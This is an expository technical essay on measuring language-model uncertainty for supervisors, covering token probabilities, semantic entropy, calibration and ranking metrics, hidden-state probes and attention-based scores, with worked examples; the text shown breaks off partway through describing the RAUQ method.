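# Making a language model's internal uncertainty readable to supervisors, and who controls the signal

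## What a supervisor can observe of a model's uncertainty

A language model writes text one small piece at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every piece that could come next and picks one. The text is equally fluent whether it is right or wrong, and researchers call its plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Uncertainty quantification is the attempt to give each answer a number that tracks how likely it is to be wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach as drawing on the model that wrote the answer. Other ways of catching hallucinations often rely on a web search or a second model.

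An estimate of a model's uncertainty is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. A supervisor is the person, organisation or separate system that must judge whether to rely on a model's output, such as a doctor reading a drafted referral letter, or a program that decides whether an answer goes straight to a customer or to a human colleague first. The channel is the whole path that information about the model's uncertainty takes from the computation to what the supervisor receives. Much of that information is lost along the way, some for mathematical reasons and some because of people's decisions.

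### From a question to a token

Suppose someone types "What is the capital of Australia?" The model splits the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers called the token's hidden state. The hidden state then passes through a stack of layers, each with two kinds of component.

Attention heads bring in information from other parts of the text. For the token at hand, each head computes a set of attention weights, one for every token up to that point. The weights add up to one, and they fix how much the head draws on each token. While the model prepares the first word of its answer, one head may draw mostly on "capital" and another on "Australia". The feed-forward network, the other kind of component, works on each position separately. Neither kind overwrites the hidden state. Each computes an update, and the layer adds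 the updates to what was there before:

$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{old}} + \Delta h_{\text{attention}} + \Delta h_{\text{feed-forward}}$

After the last layer the model rescales the hidden state to a standard size and multiplies it by a large matrix that has one row for every token in its vocabulary. The result is one raw score per token, the logit. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

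$p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Suppose the logits for Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne are 5, 4 and 2, and every other token scores too low to matter. Softmax then gives probabilities of about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. A model set to pick the most likely token will always write "Canberra", while one set to sample will write "Sydney" about a quarter of the time. Either way, the model appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one. The probability of a complete answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. People usually work with the logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities, because they can be added instead of multiplied.

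The reader sees only the name of the city the model picks. "Canberra" looks the same whether it had a probability of 0.705 or 0.999.

### Four places to look

A supervisor who wants more than the name has to take a reading earlier in the computation or ask the question more than once. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) sorts the published methods by the point in the computation at which each takes its reading, and finds four. The earliest is the separate updates that the attention heads and feed-forward networks write, along with the attention weights behind them. The second is the hidden state, which is the running sum of those updates. The third is the token probabilities. The last is the spread of meanings across whole answers, measured by having the model answer the same question several times, grouping the answers that mean the same thing, and looking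 at how the answers divide among the groups. Confidence that the model states in its text, such as "90% sure", also belongs at this last point.

Once there is a rule for which answers count as equivalent, each point follows from the one before by a fixed calculation that loses some information. Adding up the updates loses the split between them, since 3 and 4 give the same total as 2 and 5. If one head pushes towards Canberra and another towards Sydney, their updates can partly cancel, and the sum doesn't show the conflict. Converting the hidden state to probabilities loses the vector's length, because rescaling gives the same result for a hidden state and its double. Softmax also loses any amount common to all the logits, so 105, 104 and 102 give the same probabilities as 5, 4 and 2. Grouping answers by meaning loses the wording, so "10 cents" and "a tenth of a dollar" count as one answer.

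A method that reads only a later point cannot undo such a loss. Whether the loss matters depends on what the supervisor wants to find out. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with two questions put to a very small model. On a question of opinion, the token probabilities were spread over many phrasings, but the answers all took the same stance. The spread of meanings was the better measure here, because the token probabilities suggested doubt where there was little. On a mathematical question, the sampled answers were wrong but showed almost no spread in meaning, while the hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. A supervisor who wants to know whether an answer came from a supplied document or from the model's training needs the component updates, because only they record which part of the text each head drew on.

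A hidden state contains all the information that goes into the token probabilities and much more, so a method that reads it must first learn which parts are relevant to the model's uncertainty. It usually learns this from answers that someone has already marked right or wrong. Sampling many answers does not require marked examples, but it multiplies the computation needed for each question.

### Uncertainty, confidence and correctness

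Liang and colleagues usefully distinguish uncertainty from confidence, terms that much of the literature uses interchangeably. Uncertainty is the spread in the model's predictions for a question. Nobody can mark it right or wrong, because there is no true amount of spread to compare it with. Confidence is an estimate of the probability that a particular answer is right. Correctness is a fact about the answer, established by comparing the answer with a reference.

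In the Australian example, the three probabilities together express the model's uncertainty, the 0.705 can serve as its confidence in "Canberra", and correctness can be checked in an atlas. If training had left the model with a probability of 0.98 on Sydney, its uncertainty would be low and its confidence high, but its answer would be wrong. Low uncertainty is therefore only evidence of correctness, and the strength of that evidence has to be measured. Correctness also depends on the rule used to judge it, since "Canberra, in the ACT" fails a rule that requires an exact match but passes one that compares meanings. Liang and colleagues rightly object that papers adopt different rules and then compare their results.

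Statisticians also divide uncertainty by its source. Irreducible (or aleatoric) uncertainty comes from the matter itself: no amount of further data lets a model do better than 50% on the toss of a fair coin, in the example that *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives. Reducible (or epistemic) uncertainty comes from a gap in the model. Kang and colleagues mention a model trained mainly on English and then used in a language with few written sources, where more text in that language would help. The textbook way to separate the two imagines many versions of the model, all compatible with the training data. The average spread within each version counts as irreducible, and the disagreement between versions counts as reducible. In symbols, with $H$ for entropy (a measure of spread that is zero when one option has all the probability), $I$ for mutual information and $\theta$ for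 the model's parameters:

$H[y \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\, H[y \mid x, \theta] + I[y; \theta \mid x]$

Reducible and irreducible uncertainty are hard to separate in language models. Nobody can train thousands of versions of a large model, and *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) adds that outsiders rarely know what was in the training data, so they cannot check whether it included a given fact. The definitions also conflict. In *Position*, a paper on chatbots and other conversational systems, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) consider a learner that has narrowed things down to two possibilities: an outcome is certain to happen, or certain not to. The learner's reducible uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between the remaining possibilities, but close to zero if it means the number of possibilities still open. They also cite experiments in which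 estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty, across a wide range of methods, had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so both estimates measured nearly the same thing. The boundary between the two kinds also moves during a conversation, because the uncertainty in an ambiguous question is irreducible only until the model can ask what the user meant.

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses a large model to approximate how much of a small model's uncertainty is reducible. It labels the small model's uncertainty about a token reducible where the large model is confident. The remaining uncertainty still mixes real randomness with whatever the large model has not learned either. Separating reducible from irreducible uncertainty would help a supervisor decide whether to use a better model, provide a document to consult,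 or ask for a clearer request. On this evidence, no score separates the two cleanly, and most methods measure their total.

### Scoring a signal

Suppose a model answered 200 questions. It gave 100 of its answers a confidence of 0.9, and 70 of them are right. It gave the other 100 a confidence of 0.6, and 60 are right.

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is correct. For example, a model might give half its answers with 0.9 confidence and half with 0.6. If 70% of the first group and 60% of the second are correct, the model is overconfident by 0.2 on the first group and calibrated on the second. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps over groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. In this example, it is half of 0.2 plus half of 0, or 0.10.

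The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence in each answer and its outcome, where 1 stands for right and 0 for wrong, so lower is better. At a confidence of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. At 0.6, it is 0.16 for a right answer and 0.36 for a wrong one. The squared differences for the 200 answers add up to 49, so the Brier score is 49/200, or 0.245.

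AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the share of these bets won, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A tie counts as half a win by the usual convention, which *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) spells out. With 130 right answers and 70 wrong ones, there are 9,100 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 2,800 pairs and lower confidence in 1,800, and the other 4,500 are ties. That makes 5,050 wins, an AUROC of about 0.555.

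This is a poor signal. A supervisor with time to check 100 answers would check those at 0.6 and find 40 of the 70 errors, while checking 100 answers at random would find 35 on average.

Changing the confidence values while leaving the answers alone shows how far the three measures can come apart.

| Confidence values | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as above | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.555 |
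| 0.9 lowered to 0.7 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.555 |
| 0.65 for every answer | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.5 |
| 0.02 for each right answer, 0.01 for each wrong one | 0.64 | 0.624 | 1 |

Lowering 0.9 to 0.7 fixes the calibration completely but doesn't change the order of the answers, so the supervisor finds the same 40 errors. Assigning every answer 0.65, the model's overall accuracy, also gives perfect calibration, but it doesn't help the supervisor decide which answers to check. The numbers in the last row make no sense as probabilities, yet a supervisor who checked the 70 lowest would find every error. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) warns of this with the example of a model whose confidence never exceeds 0.001 in 10,000 answers but which could still have a perfect AUROC.

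*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends the Brier score over ECE because a signal can minimise the Brier score only by matching the true frequencies. That is correct, but the constant 0.65 in the table also beats the original signal on the Brier score, 0.2275 against 0.245, even though it does not rank the answers. The score has three parts, as *EpiCaR* (2026) mentions. One part depends only on overall accuracy (0.2275 here), miscalibration adds to it (0.02), and separating the answers into groups of different accuracy subtracts from it (0.0025). The original signal scores worse than the constant because its overconfidence adds more than its weak ranking subtracts.

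In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, with a reward that penalised the squared gap between its stated confidence and the outcome. Expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, fell during training. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, did not rise. Before training, nearly all the model's stated confidences were at a few high values, and training mostly changed how often it used each of them until its average confidence matched its accuracy.

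Of the 159 papers that Liang and colleagues surveyed, 146 tested their methods against whether answers were correct, and 81 of those reported only ranking measures, such as AUROC. A high AUROC supports using a method's score to decide which answers to check first, but it doesn't show that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right.

### What the later readings cost

Liang and colleagues also measured how much evidence of correctness remains at each of the four points. They trained probes, small classifiers that use a set of numbers to predict whether an answer is right, on three open models of seven or eight billion parameters. For the last point, they had each model answer every question 20 more times and compared the meanings of the answers. For each earlier point, they added readings from a single pass through the model. These are the AUROC values for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets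 of open factual questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

| Reading taken from | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component updates | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |
| Hidden states | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| Token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| Meanings of answers | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |

The order mostly matches the theory's prediction, and the differences are small. Full access to the model's internals raises AUROC by about 0.04 on the open questions. For the other two models, the gain on TriviaQA is under 0.02. On the exam, the gain nearly vanishes for all three models because a one-letter answer has no wording to discard. So a supervisor who sees only text can still learn something about a model's uncertainty, at least when the answers are short and factual and the supervisor can draw 20 extra samples.

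However, the hidden state helped most on confident errors (wrong answers with high token probabilities), which a supervisor is otherwise least likely to catch. The probes also had labelled answers to learn from at every point. When Liang and colleagues ran established methods on the same data, none did better than the matching probe, and some did much worse. The table is best read as a rough guide to how much information about uncertainty is available, and any given method will recover less.

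### Who has a hand on the channel

By training the model, the developer is the first to shape its hidden states, token probabilities and habits of phrasing. In the run by Wang and colleagues, for example, the choice of reward changed the model's stated confidence numbers without making them a better indicator of errors.

The provider runs the model, answers requests, and decides whether to return token probabilities or hidden states in addition to text. The developer and the provider are often the same company. A supervisor who runs an open model in-house becomes the provider and can take a reading at any of the four points.

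The interface designer decides how to display a signal that reaches the interface. A probability of 0.705 can appear as a number, a shade of yellow, the word "probably", or not at all. The supervisor also has some control over which signal to collect, what threshold triggers a check, and whether to judge the signal by its calibration or its ranking.

The model itself also helps control what a supervisor can observe of its uncertainty, though this doesn't require it to have a stake in the matter. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and Princeton University let models decline to answer and directly altered their internal confidence signals. The models declined less often when these signals were strengthened and more often when they were weakened. The models' stated confidence also helped predict when they would decline,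 even after accounting for token probabilities, although it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. A threshold inside the model therefore determines which doubtful answers a supervisor sees, and stated confidence helps set that threshold despite being the weaker guide to correctness.

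## Reading token probabilities and repeated answers

A supervisor who doesn't run the model can still use two of the four points: the token probabilities, if the provider returns them, and the spread of meanings across repeated answers. Token probabilities add almost nothing to the cost of an answer, but the supervisor has to pay for each repeated answer.

### Three scores from a single answer

Suppose the provider returns a log-probability for each of the $L$ tokens in an answer $y$ to a question $x$. Adding them up gives the sequence log-probability:

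$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$

The product of an answer's token probabilities measures how likely the model was to write exactly that string. Each additional token multiplies the probability by at most one, so long answers tend to score low whatever they contain. Five tokens at 0.9 each give a probability of 0.59, and twenty give 0.12.

Length-normalised surprisal removes this bias by averaging:

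$s = -\frac{1}{L} \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$

It measures how unexpected the tokens were on average, and is 0.105 for both the short and the long answer. Kang and colleagues define perplexity as $e^{s}$, while *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) calls $s$ itself perplexity. Both versions rank answers in the same order.

Averaging also has a drawback, because predictable words lower the average even when the model is just as unsure of the word that matters. If a model writes "Sydney" with a probability of 0.3, the surprisal of that one-word answer is 1.20. If it writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", with the same 0.3 on the last word and 0.99 on each of the other five, the average surprisal is only 0.21.

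Token entropy looks at the options the model had at one position, including those it didn't take:

$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v) \log p_t(v)$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. With probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035 for Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, the entropy is 0.71 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), whichever city the model writes. The surprisal depends on the city written, and is 0.35 nats for Canberra and 1.35 for Sydney. To score a whole answer, people usually average the entropy over its tokens.

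### Turning a score into a chance of being right

None of these scores is the probability that the answer is correct. Entropy isn't a probability and can exceed 1, reaching about 11.5 nats when 100,000 tokens are equally likely. The sequence probability is the probability of one exact string. A model that strongly favours Canberra still divides its probability among "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", so each wording can have a low probability even when the model is almost certain to answer Canberra. Adding up the wordings only gives the probability that the model will express that meaning, which reflects the mistakes in its training text as well as the facts. Preference training can distort the numbers further.

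To get a usable probability, the supervisor needs a set of answers that someone has marked right or wrong. Platt scaling, one of the methods Kang and colleagues describe, fits an S-shaped curve to the marks:

$P(\text{right}) = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - bs)}}$

If the best fit is $a = 2$ and $b = 2$, a surprisal of 0.35 becomes a 79% chance of being right and a surprisal of 1.35 becomes 33%. Isotonic regression instead fits a step function, constrained only so that the estimated chance never falls as confidence rises. Kang and colleagues also list min-max normalisation, which rescales the scores to between 0 and 1. It doesn't use the marks showing which answers were right, so there is no reason to read a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right. None of these conversions reverses the order of two answers, so AUROC hardly changes.

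The raw scores need a lot of correction. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 uncertainty methods on several models. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, perplexity ranked trivia answers moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.710, but had an expected calibration error of 0.74. Larger models in the same family produced lower uncertainty scores, so supervisors shouldn't carry a threshold over from one model to its successor without checking it against a new set of marked answers.

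### Separating meaning from wording

Semantic entropy is the best-known remedy for the wording problem. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes how to compute it in three steps.

The supervisor first asks the model the same question several times with sampling switched on. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers at temperature 1. This setting leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged, but they also excluded the least likely tokens at each step. They drew one more answer at temperature 0.1, where the model nearly always picks its most likely token, and judged whether that answer was right.

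The program then groups the answers, putting two together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. Each answer is read together with the question, because "Paris" on its own doesn't make a claim. "1 October 1998" entails "1998" but not the reverse, so they don't match. Farquhar and colleagues used a language model to judge entailment, choosing GPT-3.5 after also trying a much smaller model trained for the purpose. The program compares each answer in turn with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

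The last step is to take the entropy over the groups $c$:

$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x) \log P(c \mid x)$

A supervisor with log-probabilities adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the totals to sum to one. A supervisor with only text uses each group's share of the samples instead. Farquhar and colleagues call the text-only version discrete semantic entropy and found that it performs about as well.

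Suppose ten answers to "What is the capital of France?" use four wordings. "Paris" appears four times, "It's Paris" three times, "The capital of France is Paris" twice, and "Lyon" once. The entropy over wordings is

$-(0.4 \ln 0.4 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 1.28$

The first three wordings mean the same thing, so there are two groups, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1. The entropy over meanings is

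$-(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.33$

For comparison, ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30 nats. The 0.95-nat difference between the two calculations is uncertainty about phrasing. Liang and colleagues measured this difference separately and found that it correlated only weakly with correctness, which supports discarding it.

Published values of "semantic entropy" aren't always comparable, because the term doesn't always refer to the same calculation. Kang and colleagues calculate it as the plain average of $-\ln P(c \mid x)$ over the groups, without weighting each group by its probability. This gives 1.20 instead of 0.33 in the Paris example, because the single "Lyon" answer counts as much as the nine "Paris" answers together.

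Farquhar and colleagues tested their version of semantic entropy on six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions, with answers about a sentence long. Its average AUROC over the 30 combinations was 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy over wordings. The program sometimes grouped answers too strictly. One model, when asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, gave the full date in some samples and only the year in others. The program put these in separate groups and so flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

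### Consistent errors

If a model gives the same answer ten times, the semantic entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong, because there is only one group, with a share of 1. Token probabilities don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones either. If the model gives the wrong answer "Sydney" a probability of 0.98, its surprisal is only 0.02.

Farquhar and colleagues set out to detect only what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked what the drug sotorasib targets sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes answers KRAS G12D. They exclude errors that a model repeats because it learned a common misconception, makes systematic reasoning errors, or was rewarded for a falsehood in training.

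How many errors this leaves out is hard to say. Farquhar and colleagues argue that confabulations must be a main category, because semantic entropy beat a classifier trained on hidden states that could in principle catch other kinds of error too. I don't

 think that follows, since the classifier may simply have been a poor one. When Kang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on trivia questions, a hidden-state classifier had an AUROC of 0.850 and semantic entropy 0.799.

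Rephrasing a question can catch errors that repeating it misses. A method called Self-Detection asks five paraphrases of the question, groups the answers and computes the entropy over the groups. It scored 0.780 in the same trivia test, slightly below semantic entropy, and a model will still repeat a thoroughly learned misconception when the question is rephrased. Another way to catch errors is to use other models, which may not share them. For GPT-4o-mini on grade-school maths, Kang and colleagues report 0.933 for a method of this type and 0.735 for semantic entropy. For Llama-3-8B on trivia, however, the same method scored only 0.632.

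Small samples can also miss disagreement. If the model would answer "Lyon" a tenth of the time, ten samples have a 35% chance of containing no "Lyon" ($0.9^{10}$), and the entropy will then be zero. Cutting off unlikely tokens makes this worse. If the model samples only from the most likely tokens that together reach 90%, as in the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, Melbourne can never appear in the Australian example, because Canberra and Sydney add up to 96%.

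### What the extra answers buy

Scoring a single answer takes one generation and some arithmetic. Semantic entropy with ten samples takes eleven generations, including the answer under review, and between 18 and 90 entailment checks, depending on how many groups form. Kang and colleagues compared both kinds of method on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, 1,000 maths problems from GSM8K, and a set of biographies. Some of their AUROC values follow, with Llama-3-8B before the slash and GPT-4o-mini after it.

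| Method | Answers needed | TriviaQA | GSM8K | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | one | 0.763 / 0.792 | 0.730 / 0.735 | 0.660 / 0.655 |
| LARS | one, plus training | 0.861 / 0.852 | 0.834 / 0.840 | 0.677 / 0.640 |
| Semantic entropy | several | 0.799 / 0.813 | 0.699 / 0.735 | 0.682 / 0.681 |
| SAR | several | 0.804 / 0.835 | 0.768 / 0.764 | 0.674 / 0.671 |

MARS is a sequence probability that gives more weight to the tokens that answer the question. LARS is a small model, trained on graded answers, that computes a score from the question, the answer and the answer's token probabilities. SAR gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to the meaning, and to sampled answers that resemble the others.

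Semantic entropy scores 0.02 to 0.04 higher than MARS on trivia and biographies but no better on maths, which is a small gain for ten extra generations. LARS, which is trained on marked answers, clearly outperforms semantic entropy on the two sets of short questions, but loses that advantage on the biographies.

Ou and colleagues found an even smaller difference. For Qwen3-1.7B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.699, just below the 0.710 for perplexity. Their result probably differs from that of Farquhar and colleagues because the latter asked for whole sentences, which can be worded in many ways, whereas Ou and colleagues used short answers. Of the seven measures Ou and colleagues compared across four small models, the best two, Deg and EigV, used repeated answers, but plain sequence probability came third.

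Deg and EigV replace the all-or-nothing groups with graded similarity between every pair of answers. Deg is one minus the average similarity, and EigV works as a soft count of distinct meanings. In the Paris example, if pairs of answers with the same meaning have a similarity of 1 and all other pairs have 0, Deg is 0.18 and EigV is 2.

A supervisor can also combine the two approaches by scoring every answer from its token probabilities and repeating only the questions with doubtful scores. For 1,000 questions, drawing ten extra samples for each of the 200 most doubtful takes 3,000 generations in total, compared with 11,000 if every question is repeated. However, wrong answers with confident scores are not repeated, so the second check cannot catch them.

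### Weak and null results

Some tests found almost no correlation between token probability and correctness. In *Resisting Correction*, Cataneo (2026) tested the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, meaning the model before any training to follow instructions, on GSM8K. The correlation was 0.035 over 2,000 samples, with a p-value of 0.114. If right and wrong answers were equally common and the scores bell-shaped, this would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.52.

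With 2,000 samples, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about -0.01 to 0.08, so the test rules out a strong linear relationship. But it covers only one model, one task and one token measure, and Cataneo describes a set of 500 test problems without explaining where the 2,000 samples came from. The paper's conclusion that token probabilities in models of this size contain no useful signal is too broad, because perplexity reached 0.710 on trivia with the even smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

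Mathematics seems to be a hard case for small models. When Ou and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B answer GSM8K problems without any working, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.387 and semantic entropy 0.459, both below chance. The model seems to have got only about 2% of the problems right, so these figures depend on a few correct answers and are weak evidence of how the scores behave when a model can do the task.

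Programming gave weak results too. On HumanEval's 164 problems, the same model's perplexity scored 0.638, while Deg and EigV scored about 0.55, with a margin of about 0.04. Two programs can do the same thing with very different code, which makes their similarity hard to judge.

All the models in these comparisons are small or old by the standards of 2026. Farquhar and colleagues found semantic entropy stable across models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, but a supervisor of a current frontier model would need to test it again on that model.

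### Long answers

A paragraph may contain both right and wrong claims, and a supervisor can't tell from one score for the whole paragraph which claims to check. Semantic entropy in its simple form also fails, because ten sampled paragraphs will nearly always differ in some detail. Each one then forms its own group, and the entropy is 2.30 whether or not the model is reliable.

Sampling each sentence again doesn't solve this. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a new version of a sentence in a biography may cover the person's family when the original covered their profession. They therefore had a model split each biography into claims and write questions that each claim could answer. The original model answered every question three more times. For each question, they computed semantic entropy over those three answers and the original claim, then averaged the results for each claim.

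They tried this on biographies of 21 people written by GPT-4, marking 150 claims by hand. Semantic entropy ranked the claims better than asking the model whether each one was true. The test was small, and the method takes a lot of computation. A biography had about seven claims on average, so with two questions per claim it would need 42 extra answers, plus the calls to split the text and write the questions. Liang and colleagues' survey includes a method that takes less computation, which is to calculate a probability for each claim from its own tokens.

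### Answers that follow a chain of thought

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, and this changes what the probability of the answer means. Once the model has written "so the total is 42", it will write 42 as its answer with a probability near 1, however doubtful the steps that led there. The token probability is conditional on that particular chain $r$. The supervisor wants the probability of the answer $a$ across all the chains the model might have written:

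$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$

There are too many possible chains to list, but repeated sampling estimates the sum over them. Suppose six of ten sampled chains end in 42 and four end in 36, and the model assigns each answer a probability of 0.99 given its chain. The surprisal of the answer token is 0.01 nats every time, while the entropy over the ten answers is 0.67 nats.

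Averaging surprisal over the whole chain is a poor substitute because most of its tokens are wording or routine calculation, so one doubtful step among thousands of tokens hardly changes the average. Sampling avoids that problem but requires generating an already long output several times. Kang and colleagues describe a compromise that traces attention weights back from the answer to find the reasoning tokens it depended on most, then approximates the sum using only those tokens.

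Sampling whole chains still misses a flaw that every chain shares. It can also miss poor reasoning that happens to reach the same answer, so some methods in the survey by Liang and colleagues compare the chains themselves. Ou and colleagues found that how useful a method is depends on whether the model reasons before answering, so a supervisor shouldn't assume a score tested on direct answers will work on a reasoning model.

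### Agents

An agent is a model that acts in steps, for example by searching, opening files and running commands. Suppose that in a 50-step run, 49 steps each have a probability of 0.99 and one has a probability of 0.5. The average surprisal is 0.024, the same as if every step had a probability of about 0.98. A supervisor who sees only the average can't find the step that needs checking.

Scoring each step separately shows which step is doubtful, but false alarms accumulate. If a harmless step sets off an alarm 2% of the time, a run of 50 harmless steps has a 64% chance of at least one alarm, assuming the alarms are independent. The threshold for a single step therefore has to be much stricter than for a single answer. Later steps also build on earlier ones. An agent that has opened the wrong file may edit it with high token probabilities throughout, so the uncertainty shows only in the step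 where it chose the file.

Repetition is also harder, because an agent can't send the same email ten times as a test. The supervisor's system can instead sample several proposals for the next action before carrying any out, and group those that would have the same effect. This fits the definition Liang and colleagues use, in which the meaning of an output can be the action it selects. The comparisons above tested answers and short programs, not runs of an agent, so they don't show how well this method works.

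### When the list of tokens is cut short

Some interfaces return log-probabilities only for the few most likely tokens at each position. The supervisor can still calculate the sequence log-probability and the surprisal if the interface always includes the token the model wrote. If the model samples a token outside the list and the interface doesn't report it separately, the supervisor knows only that its probability was no higher than the lowest one listed.

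Token entropy is affected more, because calculating it requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the interface returns five tokens with a probability of 0.16 each. The remaining 0.2 belongs to unlisted tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the true entropy could be anywhere from about 1.9 nats, if two other tokens share the rest, to 4.1, if all the others share it equally. Rescaling the five listed probabilities to add up to one gives 1.6, which is below any possible value. The error is small when the listed tokens cover nearly all the probability, so a short list causes the largest errors at the positions where the model is least certain.

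A short list also prevents some comparisons. If "No" isn't on the list, a supervisor can't tell how close the model came to writing it instead of "Yes".

Discrete semantic entropy doesn't require token probabilities because it only counts answers. Farquhar and colleagues developed it because GPT-4 did not return token probabilities when they ran their experiments. A provider that withholds these probabilities therefore makes this kind of check more expensive, but can't prevent it if the supervisor can still sample repeated answers.

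## Reading attention weights

A supervisor can read a model's attention weights only by running the model or by getting the provider to share them. The weights are more useful as a warning that an answer may be wrong than as an explanation of why the model gave it, although they look like an explanation.

### The dispute over explanation

Researchers used to present attention as a heat map, shading words by their weight and treating the darkest as the reasons for a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. One network scored a film review 0.01, meaning strongly negative, and gave the most attention weight to the word "waste". Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the network fixed and found another set of weights that favored "was" but produced the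 same score. They also compared each word's attention weight with a measure of how strongly the word affected the output. The average rank correlation was 0.37 on film reviews and only about 0.1 on newsgroup posts.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that the correlations were weak but disputed Jain and Wallace's argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for those weights separately for each text, and no trained network had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can offer one explanation among several, so finding another explanation doesn't refute it.

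They then put a trained network's attention weights into a much simpler network, which processed each word without its neighbours, and used it to predict from hospital discharge notes whether a patient had diabetes. The simpler network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.404 with equal weights on all words and 0.753 with the trained weights. They had also trained another network to make similar predictions with different attention weights, and the simpler network scored 0.503 with those. On a similar task about anaemia, however, the alternative weights worked as well as the originals.

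Attention weights are ambiguous partly because different weights can produce the same output. A head's output is a weighted average of vectors, one per token. If three tokens contribute the numbers 1, 2 and 3, putting all the weight on the middle token gives 2, and so does splitting it equally between the other two. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, which leaves the same remainder for both patterns.

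A supervisor looking for errors doesn't have to settle this dispute. Attention can predict errors even if changing the weights would leave the answer unchanged, as long as its correlation with errors holds on new questions.

### How RAUQ turns attention into a score

In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2026) found such a correlation in a few heads that normally put a lot of weight on the preceding token. When asked what Henry VIII is holding in his portrait, Llama-3.1 8B said a falcon, but the correct answer was gloves and a dagger. One head in the 29th layer put fairly high weight on the preceding token throughout the answer, except at "falcon", where the weight dropped sharply. Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that a hallucinating model depends more on general patterns from its training and less on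 the immediate context.

Their method, RAUQ (recurrent attention-based uncertainty quantification), needs no marked answers. For an answer of $N$ tokens, let $a_i^{l,h}$ be the weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ puts on token $i-1$ while the model processes token $i$. In each layer, RAUQ picks the head with the highest average weight:

$h_l = \arg\max_h \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{i=2}^{N} a_i^{l,h}$

It then computes a confidence for each token in turn. For the first token this is simply the token's probability. For every later token it is

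$c_l(i) = \alpha P(i) + (1-\alpha)\, a_i^{l,h_l}\, c_l(i-1)$

where $P(i)$ is the token's probability and $\alpha$ sets the balance between that probability and the confidence carried over from the previous token. Averaging the negative logarithms gives a score for the layer, and the highest score among the middle layers (10 to 22 in Llama-3.1 8B) becomes the score for the answer:

$u = \max_l \left( -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log c_l(i) \right)$

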